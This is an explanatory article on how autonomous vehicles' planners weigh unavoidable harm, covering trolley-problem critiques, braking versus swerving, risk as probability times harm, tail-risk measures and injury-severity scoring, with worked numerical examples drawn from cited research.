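# Risk and cost models for autonomous machines when harm cannot be avoided

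## How a machine chooses when some harm cannot be avoided

A risk or cost model is the part of an autonomous machine's software that compares possible actions by the danger each would create, and for whom. Any machine that moves among people without a human at the controls needs one in some form, whether it is a car on a public road or a drone losing power over a crowd. Most of the time, at least one action is safe enough for everyone. Harm is unavoidable when every available action leaves someone exposed to a serious risk of injury, as when a child runs out too close for a car to stop, with a wall on one side and a cyclist on the other. The software then determines how much danger each person faces, based on choices its designers made long before. Most proposals from engineers and philosophers are for road vehicles.

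### How a planner works

An automated vehicle chooses a trajectory, which is a planned path with a speed at each moment. Software called the planner makes this choice many times a second.

The cycle starts with prediction. Sensors measure the positions and speeds of other road users, and the software predicts how they will move. Since nobody knows exactly what a cyclist will do next, the software assigns probabilities to a range of possible movements instead of predicting a single path. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, for instance, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) give each road user a bell-shaped distribution of positions and speeds, and in their examples they predict two seconds ahead.

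The planner then generates trajectories for its own vehicle. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) describes the physically possible trajectories as a continuous area of road, from which a planner can sample a finite number of paths. The planner rejects any trajectory that breaks a constraint, a condition that a trajectory either meets or fails. For example, it rejects those that end in a wall or need more grip than the tyres have. A cost function gives each remaining trajectory a number, and the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest. The vehicle follows it for a fraction of a second, and then the planner starts again with newer sensor data.

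A very small cost function might look like this:

J = w_R · R + w_D · D

Here R is the risk along the trajectory (for each person, the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause), D is the delay to the journey, and the weights w_R and w_D determine how much delay a given reduction in risk can offset. Only the ratio of the weights matters, since doubling both does not change the ranking.

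A designer can treat a rule such as "stay off the pavement" as a constraint or as a cost. The car will never break the rule if it is a constraint, however much that would reduce danger elsewhere, but it will drive onto the pavement if the rule is a cost and the gain on another term is big enough.

Weights also differ in how visible they are. In an explicit model, someone has written them down and others can read them. But a planner that favours one person's safety over another's is in effect applying a weight, even if nobody chose it, and an observer can sometimes infer it from the driving. Tolksdorf and colleagues, for example, simulated 683 scenarios of junctions, merges and highway traffic under different ways of counting risk. An "egoistic" planner counted collision risk only from the automated car's side, an "altruistic" one only from the side of the other road users, and a "collective"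 one averaged the two. The risks to the two sides can differ a good deal. A cyclist stands to lose more in a collision than the people in the car, and a driver with the automated car in the blind spot can predict its next move with less certainty than the car's software can predict the driver's.

At one T-junction the egoistic planner turned left ahead of another vehicle, while the other two versions stopped and let it pass. Across all the scenarios, moving from the egoistic to the collective planner cut the risk cost per other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent and raised the automated car's own by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. The altruistic planner had the worst overall risk because it put so much risk on the car itself. The exact percentages depend on the set-up, in which the other vehicles did not react to the automated car and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about it.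 An engineer could write the egoistic version in good faith as plain collision avoidance, and the car would give no weight to other drivers' risk even though nobody had explicitly set that weight to zero.

### The trolley and the tunnel

Public discussion of these choices came mostly from philosophy. In the trolley problem, which goes back to Philippa Foot in 1967, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a switch to send it down another track, where it will kill one. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes how writers adapted the case by replacing the trolley with an automated vehicle, the bystander with the vehicle's pre-programmed software, and the track with a road that has a barrier along it.

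Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, described an early version of this problem in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). In his tunnel problem, an autonomous car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child, or it can swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar focused on who should make that choice. He compared it to an end-of-life decision in medicine, where doctors leave deeply personal questions to the patient, and concluded that designers who fix one answer for every passenger are paternalistic. He accepted that manufacturers could not ask passengers about every scenario. The medical comparison is imperfect because the passenger's preference also decides what happens to the child, while a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only their own life.

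Objections to using such cases as a guide to software soon followed. Many of them point out that the trolley problem specifies who will die, while nobody can know this in advance on a road, where a slightly different speed or angle of impact can mean a very different injury. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids emphasized this uncertainty in 2016. In their example, a car with five passengers must either hit an oncoming truck or swerve and kill an elderly pedestrian, but as Davnall (2019) points out in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, they go on to restate both outcomes as merely likely. Nyholm and Smids also noted that a bystander at the switch has seconds to decide and deserves some leniency for a bad decision, while a design team has as long as it wants and its decision applies to every car of the model.

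Geisslinger and colleagues add that the trolley problem offers only two options, while a vehicle has a continuous range of trajectories. Unlike the bystander, who can leave the switch alone, a planner has no initial setting to keep, because it computes every trajectory, including the one straight ahead. Trolley cases also often omit how the danger arose. Someone may have stepped into the road against a red light or driven a truck out of its lane. Geisslinger and colleagues cite Antti Kauppinen's argument that responsibility for creating the danger must count once an accident is inevitable.

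Some of these problems can be fixed within the method. Basl and Behrends point out in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that a philosopher can write uncertainty into a case, for example with a switch that has only an 80 percent chance of diverting the trolley, or can state who will be legally liable. Missing history and extra options can be added in the same way. These additions take away some of the simplicity that made the cases attractive, but they don't make them useless.

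It is harder to adapt the trolley cases to the fact that decisions come in sequence. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, explains this with a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model she expected automated vehicles to use. The vehicle's sensors never capture everything, so the software assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. This set of probabilities is called a belief, and a policy assigns an action to each belief. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Each new observation updates the belief before the next action. The same policy covers slowing down beside a row of parked cars and responding if a child runs out from between them, so neither choice is isolated from the other in the model.

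Roff also doubted that anyone could train a learning system to handle trolley cases. Such a system needs a great many attempts, and she mentions researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who let an autonomous aircraft crash more than 11,500 times so that it would learn to navigate. It also needs someone to specify the right action beforehand, and in these dilemmas people disagree about what that is. Her argument shows that a verdict on a single case is a poor basis for a policy. The dilemma remains, however, because a machine following a good policy can still reach a situation where every available action is bad, and the rewards or costs in its model will determine how it ranks them.

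Basl and Behrends illustrate their own objection with a disagreement between two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to train the car only on typical driving because emergencies with no safe way out are so rare. The other wants such emergencies to make up half the training data. The first replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving and so put it into emergencies more often. If the first programmer is right, the team should leave the emergencies out, even if the resulting car would in a rare case veer into five people instead of one. The principle of saving as many lives as possible, correctly applied to the whole design, can therefore recommend a car that violates it in a particular emergency.

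Competition for training data is less of a problem when less of the driving is learned, because an engineer can change one weight in a hand-written cost function without retraining the system that detects pedestrians. But the same function also scores trajectories on ordinary streets, so a weight chosen for the tunnel case will change how the car passes a bus stop.

### Could the car simply brake?

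Some engineers think a vehicle that cannot avoid harm should almost always "slam on the brakes", as Andrew Chatham, then at Google's X project, put it. Davnall quotes him and gives the most careful argument for this view.

The argument depends on tyre grip. A rolling tyre grips the road better than a sliding one, but it starts to slide if the force on it exceeds a maximum. Braking and steering both count towards that maximum. A car that swerves must therefore either brake less hard, and hit whatever it hits at a higher speed, or exceed the maximum and skid. Davnall cites research in which a pedestrian's risk of death at an impact speed of 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. A skidding car may also spin and take the impact on its side, where it protects its occupants badly. For drivers in impacts at 30 mph, the risk of death was 3 percent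 from the front and 25 percent from the side.

To justify swerving despite this, the software would need to know that the people straight ahead stood to suffer much more than the people to the side. Davnall doubts that it could. A car's sensors detect a crowd from the side and miss whoever is standing at the back, and clothing hides frailty. Facts about a person's life would have to come from databases, which would seriously intrude on privacy. Davnall concludes that braking in a straight line is always the least risky choice, provided that no other vehicle is involved, even as an obstacle.

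Geisslinger and colleagues reply that the argument fails when the obstacles are at different distances. Braking at a constant rate a over a distance d reduces a speed v to the square root of v² − 2ad. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that brakes at 8 metres per second squared will therefore hit an object 20 metres ahead at about 32 km/h. If swerving leaves only 6 metres per second squared for braking, but the other object is 30 metres away along the new path, the car will hit that object at about 23 km/h. The second impact is slower despite the weaker braking because the car has 10 more metres in which to brake.

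The example refutes the claim that braking is always the better choice, but it leaves out the danger of a skid and the limits of the sensors, so it does not show that swerving is better in practice. Davnall's physics supports braking as a strong default, and a planner that includes the probability of losing control in its risk estimates should choose to brake in most emergencies without a separate braking rule. In the other emergencies, it would have to compare the danger to one person with the danger to another.

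### What simplified cases are good for

Patrick Lin, a philosopher whom Roff quotes, defends the trolley problem as a way of isolating assumptions. Real crashes have dozens of features, and a thought experiment holds most of them fixed so that we can ask whether the number of people harmed matters, or whether killing is worse than letting die. The question about numbers applies almost unchanged to a cost function, because adding up people's risks already makes the number of people count. The distinction between killing and letting die applies less well, because a planner has no default action that would count as standing aside.

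Basl and Behrends similarly hold that philosophers normally use the cases to test general principles. An intolerable answer in a simple case counts against a principle whatever happens on real roads, and even where it would be a mistake to program the verdict on that case into a car. In 2018, Geoff Keeling constructed scenarios to challenge Derek Leben's proposal that a crashing car should give the best possible chance to whoever is worst off. Roff's worry that philosophers disagree about the verdicts still applies, and it limits the method to cases where the answer is reasonably clear.

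### Between a cyclist and a truck

A machine may have to weigh one person's risk against another's even when there is no emergency. If an automated car is in a lane with a cyclist on its right and a truck on its left, moving left makes the cyclist safer but puts the people in the car in more danger from the truck. Moving right does the reverse. The truck driver is fairly safe either way. Braking does not remove the trade-off, because at any speed the car has to be somewhere between the two.

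Manufacturers have known for years that a car's position in its lane shifts risk between road users. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a Google patent on adjusting that position. The patent covers a car that protects itself by moving away from a large object such as a truck, even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other side. It also covers a car that leaves more room for vulnerable road users (people without a vehicle body around them). Waymo (2016), which grew out of Google's project, wrote that its cars slow down or "nudge over" when a parked car has its door open near a cyclist, so that the rider has space to go around it. The cycling news site road.cc remarked of Google's car that giving cyclists extra room in theory puts the occupants at greater risk, and called this an ethical choice. Human drivers face the same problem whenever they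 overtake a bicycle with traffic coming towards them, but they settle it individually and mostly without thinking. *How do oncoming traffic and cyclist lane position influence cyclist overtaking* (Rasch, Boda and colleagues) reports a test-track study of this manoeuvre.

These invented numbers show how much the machine's choice depends on the weights. The risks are in arbitrary units, and the last three columns give the total cost under different weights.

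| Position of the car | Risk to cyclist | Risk to car's occupant | Equal weights | Cyclist's risk counts double | Occupant's risk counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the truck | 2 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 29 |
| In the middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Near the cyclist | 12 | 2 | 14 | 26 | 18 |

With equal weights, the planner keeps to the middle. If the cyclist's risk counts double, it moves towards the truck, and if the occupant's risk counts triple, it moves towards the cyclist. A constraint rules out positions regardless of the weights. Suppose the designers forbid any position that puts more than 10 units of risk on one person. This rules out the position near the cyclist, so even the planner that gives the occupant's risk triple weight must keep to the middle.

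Suppose a developer sets no weights and just instructs the car to stay in the middle of the gap. Anyone with the risk figures can calculate that the middle has the lowest weighted risk only if the cyclist's risk counts for between 0.43 and 1.33 times the occupant's, so the developer has unintentionally chosen a weight in that range.

Each pass carries a very small risk and would hardly qualify as unavoidable harm on its own, but the risks add up over a whole fleet. Krügel and Uhl refer to the idea of a "statistical trolley", in which the same traffic situation occurs a million times, some collisions are bound to happen, and the lane position affects who is in them. They caution against using this idea to apply trolley verdicts to the road, because moving the car can replace the risk of a more likely but mild collision with the risk of a less likely but severe one, and the trolley problem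 does not include this trade-off.

Agreeing on the purpose of autonomous cars does not settle where they should drive in a lane. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) start from the point that everyone agrees the cars should save lives, but two lane positions can lead to the same number of deaths among different people. The ethicist Johannes Himmelreich calls extreme situations a distraction, because everyday ones raise the hard questions and a whole city or society has to agree on the answers. He is right that everyday driving matters more in sheer quantity, but emergencies still need an answer, and a planner with a single cost function handles them with the same weights it uses for everyday driving.

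Proposals for how a machine should choose between harms follow four main approaches. The first is to use an explicit cost model, in which the weights given to different harms are numbers that anyone can inspect. The second is to set strict rules that forbid certain actions, or that rank aims so that no gain on a lower aim can make up for a loss on a higher one. The third is to learn the weights from people, either from what they say a car should do or from how they drive. The fourth is to find situations in which the right action is not in dispute and draw principles from them for disputed ones.

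## Risk as probability times harm

An explicit cost model needs a number for the danger that each trajectory creates for each person. The usual choice is the risk

R = p × H

where p is the probability that the person will be in a collision if the car follows the trajectory, and H is a harm score from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst injury), which the software estimates from facts such as speed and mass. A cyclist with a 2 percent chance of a collision with a harm score of 0.5 has a risk of 0.01.

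Probability times harm is an expected value, the average harm over many repetitions of the same situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) dates such calculations to the 17th century, but traces the use of the word "risk" for them to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built a planner on this definition. They note that a car has to accept some risk to avoid the "freezing robot problem", in which the machine stays where it is because every possible movement carries some chance of a collision.

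A single harm score is a simplification because the same two vehicles can collide in different ways. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) gives each type of collision its own harm score, multiplies each score by the probability of that collision, and adds the results. If a trajectory has a 1 percent chance of a head-on crash with a harm score of 0.8 and a 2 percent chance of a rear-end crash with a score of 0.1, the risk is 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.01.

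### Where the probability comes from

The 2022 planner calculates p from a predicted spread of positions. A neural network predicts the most likely path of each road user, with a two-dimensional bell curve of possible positions around it at each moment. The probability of a collision is the share of those positions in which the road user would overlap with the planner's own car, given where the car would be at that moment. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (Steppich and Gerdts, 2026) simplifies this by treating the car and the other road user as points and drawing a disk around the car's planned position. The disk is large enough to allow for the size of both, plus a safety margin, and p depends on how much of the spread falls inside it.

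An invented one-dimensional example shows how sensitive the result is to the software's estimate of uncertainty. A car is about to pass a cyclist with a gap of 1 metre. The software predicts that the cyclist's sideways position will vary around the expected line with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. A collision then requires the cyclist to drift at least two standard deviations towards the car, which has a probability of about 2.3 percent. If the car leaves another 25 centimetres, the probability falls to about 0.6 percent. An overconfident standard deviation of 0.4 metres would give the same figure with the original gap, although the cyclist would be no safer.

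In simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, the neural network often predicted physically impossible movements and was too confident about the first moments, so they replaced those predictions with a simple model of constant speed and turning. They also had to set a minimum spread for the probability distribution because their program adds up probabilities on a grid of points. A very narrow distribution can fall between the points, which gives a risk of zero even when the vehicles collide.

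The probability of a collision also depends on the vehicles' shapes. An exact calculation for two rectangles has to cover position in two directions and heading, which takes too long for many planners. Developers can instead draw thousands of random positions and count the overlaps, but *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* (2025) notes that the result varies slightly between runs on the same inputs. Using circles is faster, but a single circle around a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide sticks out about 1.5 metres on each side, so an ordinary pass of a cyclist could count as a crash. Several smaller circles fit better, but *MoCCA* (2026), which proposes another approximation with circles, warns that they can lead to an underestimate of the probability.

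All of this assumes that the software has correctly identified who is on the road. Geisslinger and colleagues listed other sources of error in 2021: noisy sensors with limited range, hidden areas, wrong classifications, and mistakes about the position of other road users or of the car itself. Their 2022 planner models only the uncertainty in its predictions of movement. If the software misclassifies a waiting pedestrian as a post, the planner may predict no movement and also use the wrong harm score. A child hidden behind a parked van has no predicted path and so adds nothing to the calculated risk. In the 2021 paper, Geisslinger and colleagues proposed raising the collision probability of trajectories close to hidden areas, which could make the car slow down beside the van. This accounts for people whom the designers expect in hidden areas, but not for a visible pedestrian whom the software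 has misclassified.

The car's own movement can also change what others do. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a car that slows down near a crossing, which makes a pedestrian more likely to step out. To account for this, a planner needs a separate prediction for each trajectory it considers.

### One number for a whole trajectory

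The calculation so far gives a separate p and H for each moment of the trajectory. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp reduce these to one number for each possible collision partner by taking the highest value of p × H over time:

R = max over time of (p × H)

Suppose the collision probability p is 0.02 and the harm H is 0.3 after one second, and p is 0.01 and H is 0.8 after two seconds. The products are 0.006 and 0.008, and the risk is the larger of the two, 0.008. The later moment determines the risk, even though a collision is less likely then, because the harm would be greater.

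They take the maximum because the probabilities at different moments are not independent. A cyclist who is dangerously close now will almost certainly still be close a tenth of a second later. Adding twenty such values of 0.01 would give 0.2 for what may be a single 1 percent chance of a collision. But the maximum can also be too low. If a car first passes a cyclist closely and then cuts in ahead, these are partly separate chances of a collision, and the maximum includes only the larger one. With a constant harm score, the true value lies between the maximum and the sum. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) aims at the true value, the probability of an overlap at any time, but notes that no general formula exists for it, so the planner has to approximate it.

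Collisions with different partners need another formula. If they are independent, the combined risk is

R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…(1 − Rₙ)

For an automated car with a risk of 0.01 from a van and 0.02 from a truck, the formula gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0298. Adding the risks would give 0.03, because addition double-counts the cases in which both collisions happen. The difference is negligible here, but for ten collision partners with a risk of 0.2 each, the sum is 2, while the formula gives about 0.89. Steppich and Gerdts also reject dividing the sum by the number of obstacles, since this can make the probability implausibly low. The formula is strictly for probabilities, and R is a probability multiplied by a score. The result has an exact meaning if H is the probability of a serious injury in a collision, because R is then the probability of being seriously injured.

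Independence is a convenient assumption, but a single cause can produce several failures. In the Stanford Encyclopedia entry's example, three safety valves each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If they are all in the same factory hall, the chance that they fail together is higher than one in a billion, because one fire could destroy all three. In a car, ice or a faulty sensor could likewise cause several things to go wrong at once. In the example with the van and the truck, the combined risk must be between 0.02 and 0.03 however the two events are related, but the chance of both happening could be as high as 0.01, fifty times what independence implies.

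The 2022 planner uses this formula only for the automated car itself, when checking the car's risk against a maximum acceptable level. The stated reason is that a car can list most of the things it might hit but has much less information about what else endangers a cyclist beside it.

### Risk from whose side

Tolksdorf and colleagues compared egoistic, altruistic and collective planners, which differ in whose risk they count. To calculate the risk from another road user's perspective, the software has to estimate how well that person can predict the car's movements.

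The researchers ran each scenario once with the egoistic planner and three times with each of the other two planners, setting other drivers' uncertainty about the car to low, moderate and high. In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when uncertainty was low, but slowed down and merged further back when it was moderate or high.

The collective planner reduced the modelled risk to other road users and increased the car's by a smaller amount, but nobody knows how these differences would translate into injuries. T-junctions made up 547 of the 683 scenarios, so they dominate the totals. Because the other vehicles did not react to the car, a higher uncertainty level raised the calculated risk of a given trajectory without making a crash any more likely in the simulation. On a real road, a surprised driver may well swerve, and it makes sense to count that danger.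 But the researchers had no model of how large it is, and they set the uncertainty level by hand, using the same value for every other road user in a scenario.

Tolksdorf and colleagues also criticise the 2022 planner for ignoring differences in both harm and uncertainty. They are right about uncertainty, but the planner does account for differences in harm. Its harm formula uses the masses of both parties and has a separate version for people who are not enclosed in a vehicle, so it can give a cyclist a higher harm score than the driver in the same collision.

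### What the product leaves out

A 90 percent chance of a bruise with a harm score of 0.01 and a 0.9 percent chance of death with a harm score of 1 both give a risk of 0.009. A planner that minimises R treats them as equal, although most people would prefer one to the other. Geisslinger and colleagues recognise this and give their cost function a separate term for the worst possible harm.

A harm score of 0.01 for a bruise means that a hundred bruises are as bad as one death, and anyone who disagrees can lower it. Changing the score works for comparisons between different injuries, but not when the injury is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people will die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so a rule that minimises expected deaths must choose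 the small chance of fifty deaths, which leaves no room for extra caution about disasters.

Expected value also ignores how risk is distributed among people. The same entry compares a 90 percent chance of death for one person with a 1 percent chance for each of a hundred people. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so the rule exposes the one person to near-certain death. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a starker example in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). A factory has a serious gas leak, and the only repairman available has a 90 percent chance of dying if he goes in. If the factory releases the gas instead, 10,000 neighbours each have a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Hansson argues that a rational person may refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him. That is hard to accept when releasing the gas means ten expected deaths rather than 0.9. But the figures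 are also the same whether the repairman volunteers or his manager orders him in, and this difference surely matters.

If a car squeezes past a cyclist to save ten seconds, its passenger has chosen the trip and gains the time. The cyclist neither chose the risk nor benefits from it, but this makes no difference to R. When a planner adds up everyone's risks and benefits, a large enough gain for one person can justify any danger to another. In another article, Hansson calls this "collectivist" weighing and says it is standard in conventional risk analysis.

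Requiring everyone's consent is impractical because, as Hansson points out, any resident could then veto all driving in town. His book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) has a chapter on fair exchanges of risk. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia entry summarises, people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but this right can give way if the risk is part of a fair system that works to their advantage. Drivers exchange risks in this way, since each endangers the others. A cyclist who never drives puts others at much less risk, so would have to benefit in some other way, perhaps from safer streets. A planner cannot apply this test to a single trajectory, but its designers can use it when they set weights and limits on R.

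Hansson himself gives the best argument for expected value. If a region expects 300 traffic deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, then about 100 more people will actually die each year without them, because chance evens out over so many accidents. He accepts that there is a case for regulating car safety equipment on this basis. Similar reasoning applies to the software of a large fleet, which makes the same kinds of decision millions of times. This is a strong reason to use expected harm for the total. But the estimates of p and H must be right on average, because errors that always go in the same direction do not even out. The argument also does not settle who should bear the harm, since a fleet could reach its lowest total by always putting cyclists at more risk.

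### Tail-risk measures

One way to account for rare disasters is to look at the worst outcomes instead of the average. Engineers have borrowed measures that do this from finance. In *Risk-Aware Robotics*, Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) explain these measures using the example of a rescue robot that has to cross rubble. The robot may find no acceptable path if it plans for the worst case, but planning for the average may lead it to take a path that ends the mission.

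Value at risk is the harm at the edge of the worst outcomes, for example the level that only the worst 5 percent exceed. Conditional value at risk is the average harm within that worst share, which statisticians call the tail. For a harm X and a tail of size β, it is

CVaR = min over z of [z + E(max(X − z, 0)) / β]

where E is the expected value. With β = 1 the measure equals the ordinary average, and as β approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. The table applies both measures to the bruise and the death from above.

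| Measure | 90% chance of a bruise (0.01) | 0.9% chance of death (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Value at risk, worst 5% | 0.01 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 5% | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 1% | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Worst case | 0.01 | 1 |

Value at risk makes the chance of death look harmless because death is unlikely enough to fall beyond the 5 percent threshold. Wongpiromsarn notes as a weakness that the measure does not reflect how bad outcomes are past that threshold. Conditional value at risk does reflect this, and by that measure the bruise is clearly the better option.

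Conditional value at risk helps much less when every option is very unlikely to cause harm. If the chance of any harm is smaller than the tail β, it equals the expected value divided by β, so it ranks the options in the same order. In the comparison between one death and fifty, a 5 percent tail gives 0.02 for the single death and 0.01 for the fifty, so the chance of fifty deaths still ranks as the better option. The order changes only with a tail smaller than 0.05 percent, or the worst 1 in 2,000 outcomes. Estimating such a small tail would typically require a great many simulated outcomes, and the estimate would depend on the rarest movements, which are the hardest to predict. Steppich and Gerdts decided against conditional value at risk partly because the calculation may be too slow for real-time use.

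In an emergency the probabilities are much higher, and the size of the tail can determine which option the planner chooses. Suppose a car must choose between a 50 percent chance of an injury with a harm score of 0.3 and a 1 percent chance of death, which has a harm score of 1. The expected values are 0.15 and 0.01, which strongly favours the small chance of death. Averaging over the worst 5 percent of outcomes gives 0.3 and 0.2, which favours the same option. But a 1 percent tail gives 0.3 and 1, so the planner would choose the even chance of injury. The switch comes at a tail of about 3.3 percent. Setting the tail size is therefore a moral choice, as is setting a weight in the cost function.

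Tail measures also ignore consent and benefit, and they can make an unfair distribution worse. If the planner applies a 5 percent tail to the total number of deaths, exposing one person to a 90 percent chance of death scores 1. Exposing a hundred people to independent 1 percent chances scores about 3.4, because several of them die in the worst outcomes. The planner would therefore endanger the one person. It would make the same choice using expected deaths, but the gap between the options would be much smaller, at 0.9 versus 1. If the planner applied the tail measure to each person separately, the one person would score 1 and each of the hundred would score 0.2, but it would still need a rule for comparing a single score of 1 with a hundred scores of 0.2.

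## Putting different injuries on one scale

A risk figure is only as accurate as the harm score H used to calculate it, and a planner has to estimate H before a crash from what its sensors can measure. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), explains how the Munich group behind the 2022 planner does this. The software first calculates how much a collision would change each party's speed, then converts that change into a probability of serious injury, which serves as the harm score.

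### From a change of speed to an injury

For two road users A and B, the change in A's speed is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root gives the speed at which the two come together. In a head-on crash this is the sum of their speeds, and in a rear-end crash it is the difference. The fraction in front divides that speed between them, and the lighter party gets the larger share.

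Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by 1,500/1,590 × 50, or about 47 km/h, and the car's by 90/1,590 × 50, or about 3 km/h. These figures are approximate because the formula assumes that the car and cyclist move off together after the impact, which doesn't happen if the cyclist is thrown over the bonnet.

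The second formula turns the speed change into a harm score:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ · Δv − c_area))

This is a logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape from near 0 to near 1. The coefficient c₁ determines how steeply it rises, and c_area adjusts the curve for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. H is the probability of an injury of level 3 or higher on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS3+). The scale classifies people by their single worst injury, from 1 (minor) through 3 (serious) to 6 (unsurvivable). The group fitted the curve to crash records from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), once for people inside vehicles and once for pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists get the higher score at the same speed change.

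*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the same two formulas to train a driving program by trial and error. Its coefficients are c₀ = 4.457 and c₁ = 0.177, for speeds in metres per second, with a c_area of 0.244 for a side impact and −0.431 for a rear impact. With these coefficients, a person in the car in the example has a harm score of about 0.013. But the curve gives 0.011 even for a speed change of zero, when the true harm is zero. Geisslinger acknowledges this error and expects it not to matter, because two parties with no difference in speed do not collide. It matters a little when a heavy vehicle hits a light road user, because the heavy vehicle's speed hardly changes. In the example, the error makes up nearly nine tenths of the occupant's score, so the model overstates the danger to people in a car that hits a cyclist.

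Li and Okhrin list no separate coefficients for pedestrians and cyclists. With the coefficients they do list, the cyclist would score only about 0.11, the same as a car occupant whose speed changed by 47 km/h. Their training also uses a second, much cruder scale of harm. Whatever the speed, the program loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. By themselves, these points make driving off an empty road as bad as hitting a pedestrian, but a limit on risk, calculated from the harm scores, also shapes what the program learns.

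### What the score leaves out

Geisslinger and colleagues leave out property damage because they think personal injury must clearly come first. They also leave out age, sex and quality of life, in line with ethics guidelines and the law in many countries.

Other gaps come from missing information. A car cannot reliably detect how many people are in another vehicle, where they sit or whether they wear seat belts. It has much more information about itself. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) estimates the danger to an automated car's own occupants from how far its front would crumple, given its speed and loaded mass. It uses a computer model of a 2010 Toyota Yaris and counts any crumpling beyond 0.59 metres as high risk. A planner could not make the same estimate for an unfamiliar car in the next lane.

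Missing information also caused a problem in the Munich group's crash data. A crash on the driver's side appeared worse than the same crash on the other side because the driver's seat is more likely to be occupied. Geisslinger calls this a bias, and the group removed it by making the scores symmetrical. But hitting the passenger side does injure fewer people on average, so the difference was real for a planner that cannot see who is in a car. Symmetrical scores give up some accuracy so that the planner does not favor hitting the passenger side.

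Leaving out age also disadvantages older pedestrians. They are more likely to die at a given impact speed, so an average curve underestimates the harm to them, and a planner that relies on it will leave them less room than it would with an accurate score. Correcting this would require the car to estimate people's ages.

### Death and lifelong disability

Geisslinger and colleagues say they deliberately do not decide whether death or a lifelong disabling injury is worse. They argue that they can avoid the question by keeping the model abstract and using only general relationships, such as higher speeds causing more severe harm.

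A planner can compare two versions of the same collision without ranking death against disability, because a slower impact makes both less likely. But a planner multiplies harm by probability, so the size of each injury's score matters as well as the order. Even MAIS3+ ranks injuries, because it gives a death and a serious fracture the same weight.

In an invented example, trajectory A has a 10 percent chance of a collision, which would cause a level 3 injury in 20 percent of cases and nothing worse. Trajectory B has a 2 percent chance of a collision, which would cause a level 3 injury in 40 percent of cases and death in another 40 percent. The risk of a level 3 injury or worse is 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.020 for A and 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 for B, so the planner chooses B, even though B carries a 0.8 percent risk of death and A carries none. If a level 3 injury counts for about a tenth of a death, as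 it does in US government cost estimates, the expected harm from B is more than four times that from A.

A planner can make this distinction without detailed medical predictions. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) uses separate curves for each injury level and for death, all calculated from the speed change alone. But above 85 km/h, the curve for any injury is inconsistent with the curves for more severe injuries, even though it should always be the highest.

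*EPSM* (2025), a measure of how safely an automated vehicle perceives its surroundings, ranks death above other injuries. Its severity score lies between 0.8 and 1 when a pedestrian or cyclist's chance of dying is above 50 percent. When the chance of death is lower but the combined chance of death or serious injury is above 50 percent, the score lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The score can sort collisions into bands, but it would distort a risk calculation because a 50 percent chance of death scores 0.8 and certain death scores only 1.

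The definition of a serious injury also affects the score. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) fits logistic curves to a German crash database and finds that a car hit in the driver's cabin at 60 km/h has about a 30 percent probability of severe or fatal injury. For a stationary car hit in the side by another of equal mass, Li and Okhrin's coefficients give about 6 percent. The two databases may differ both in the crashes they contain and in what they class as severe, so the gap doesn't mean that either figure is wrong. But a designer who took the cyclist's curve from one database and the car occupant's from the other could unknowingly change their relative weight severalfold.

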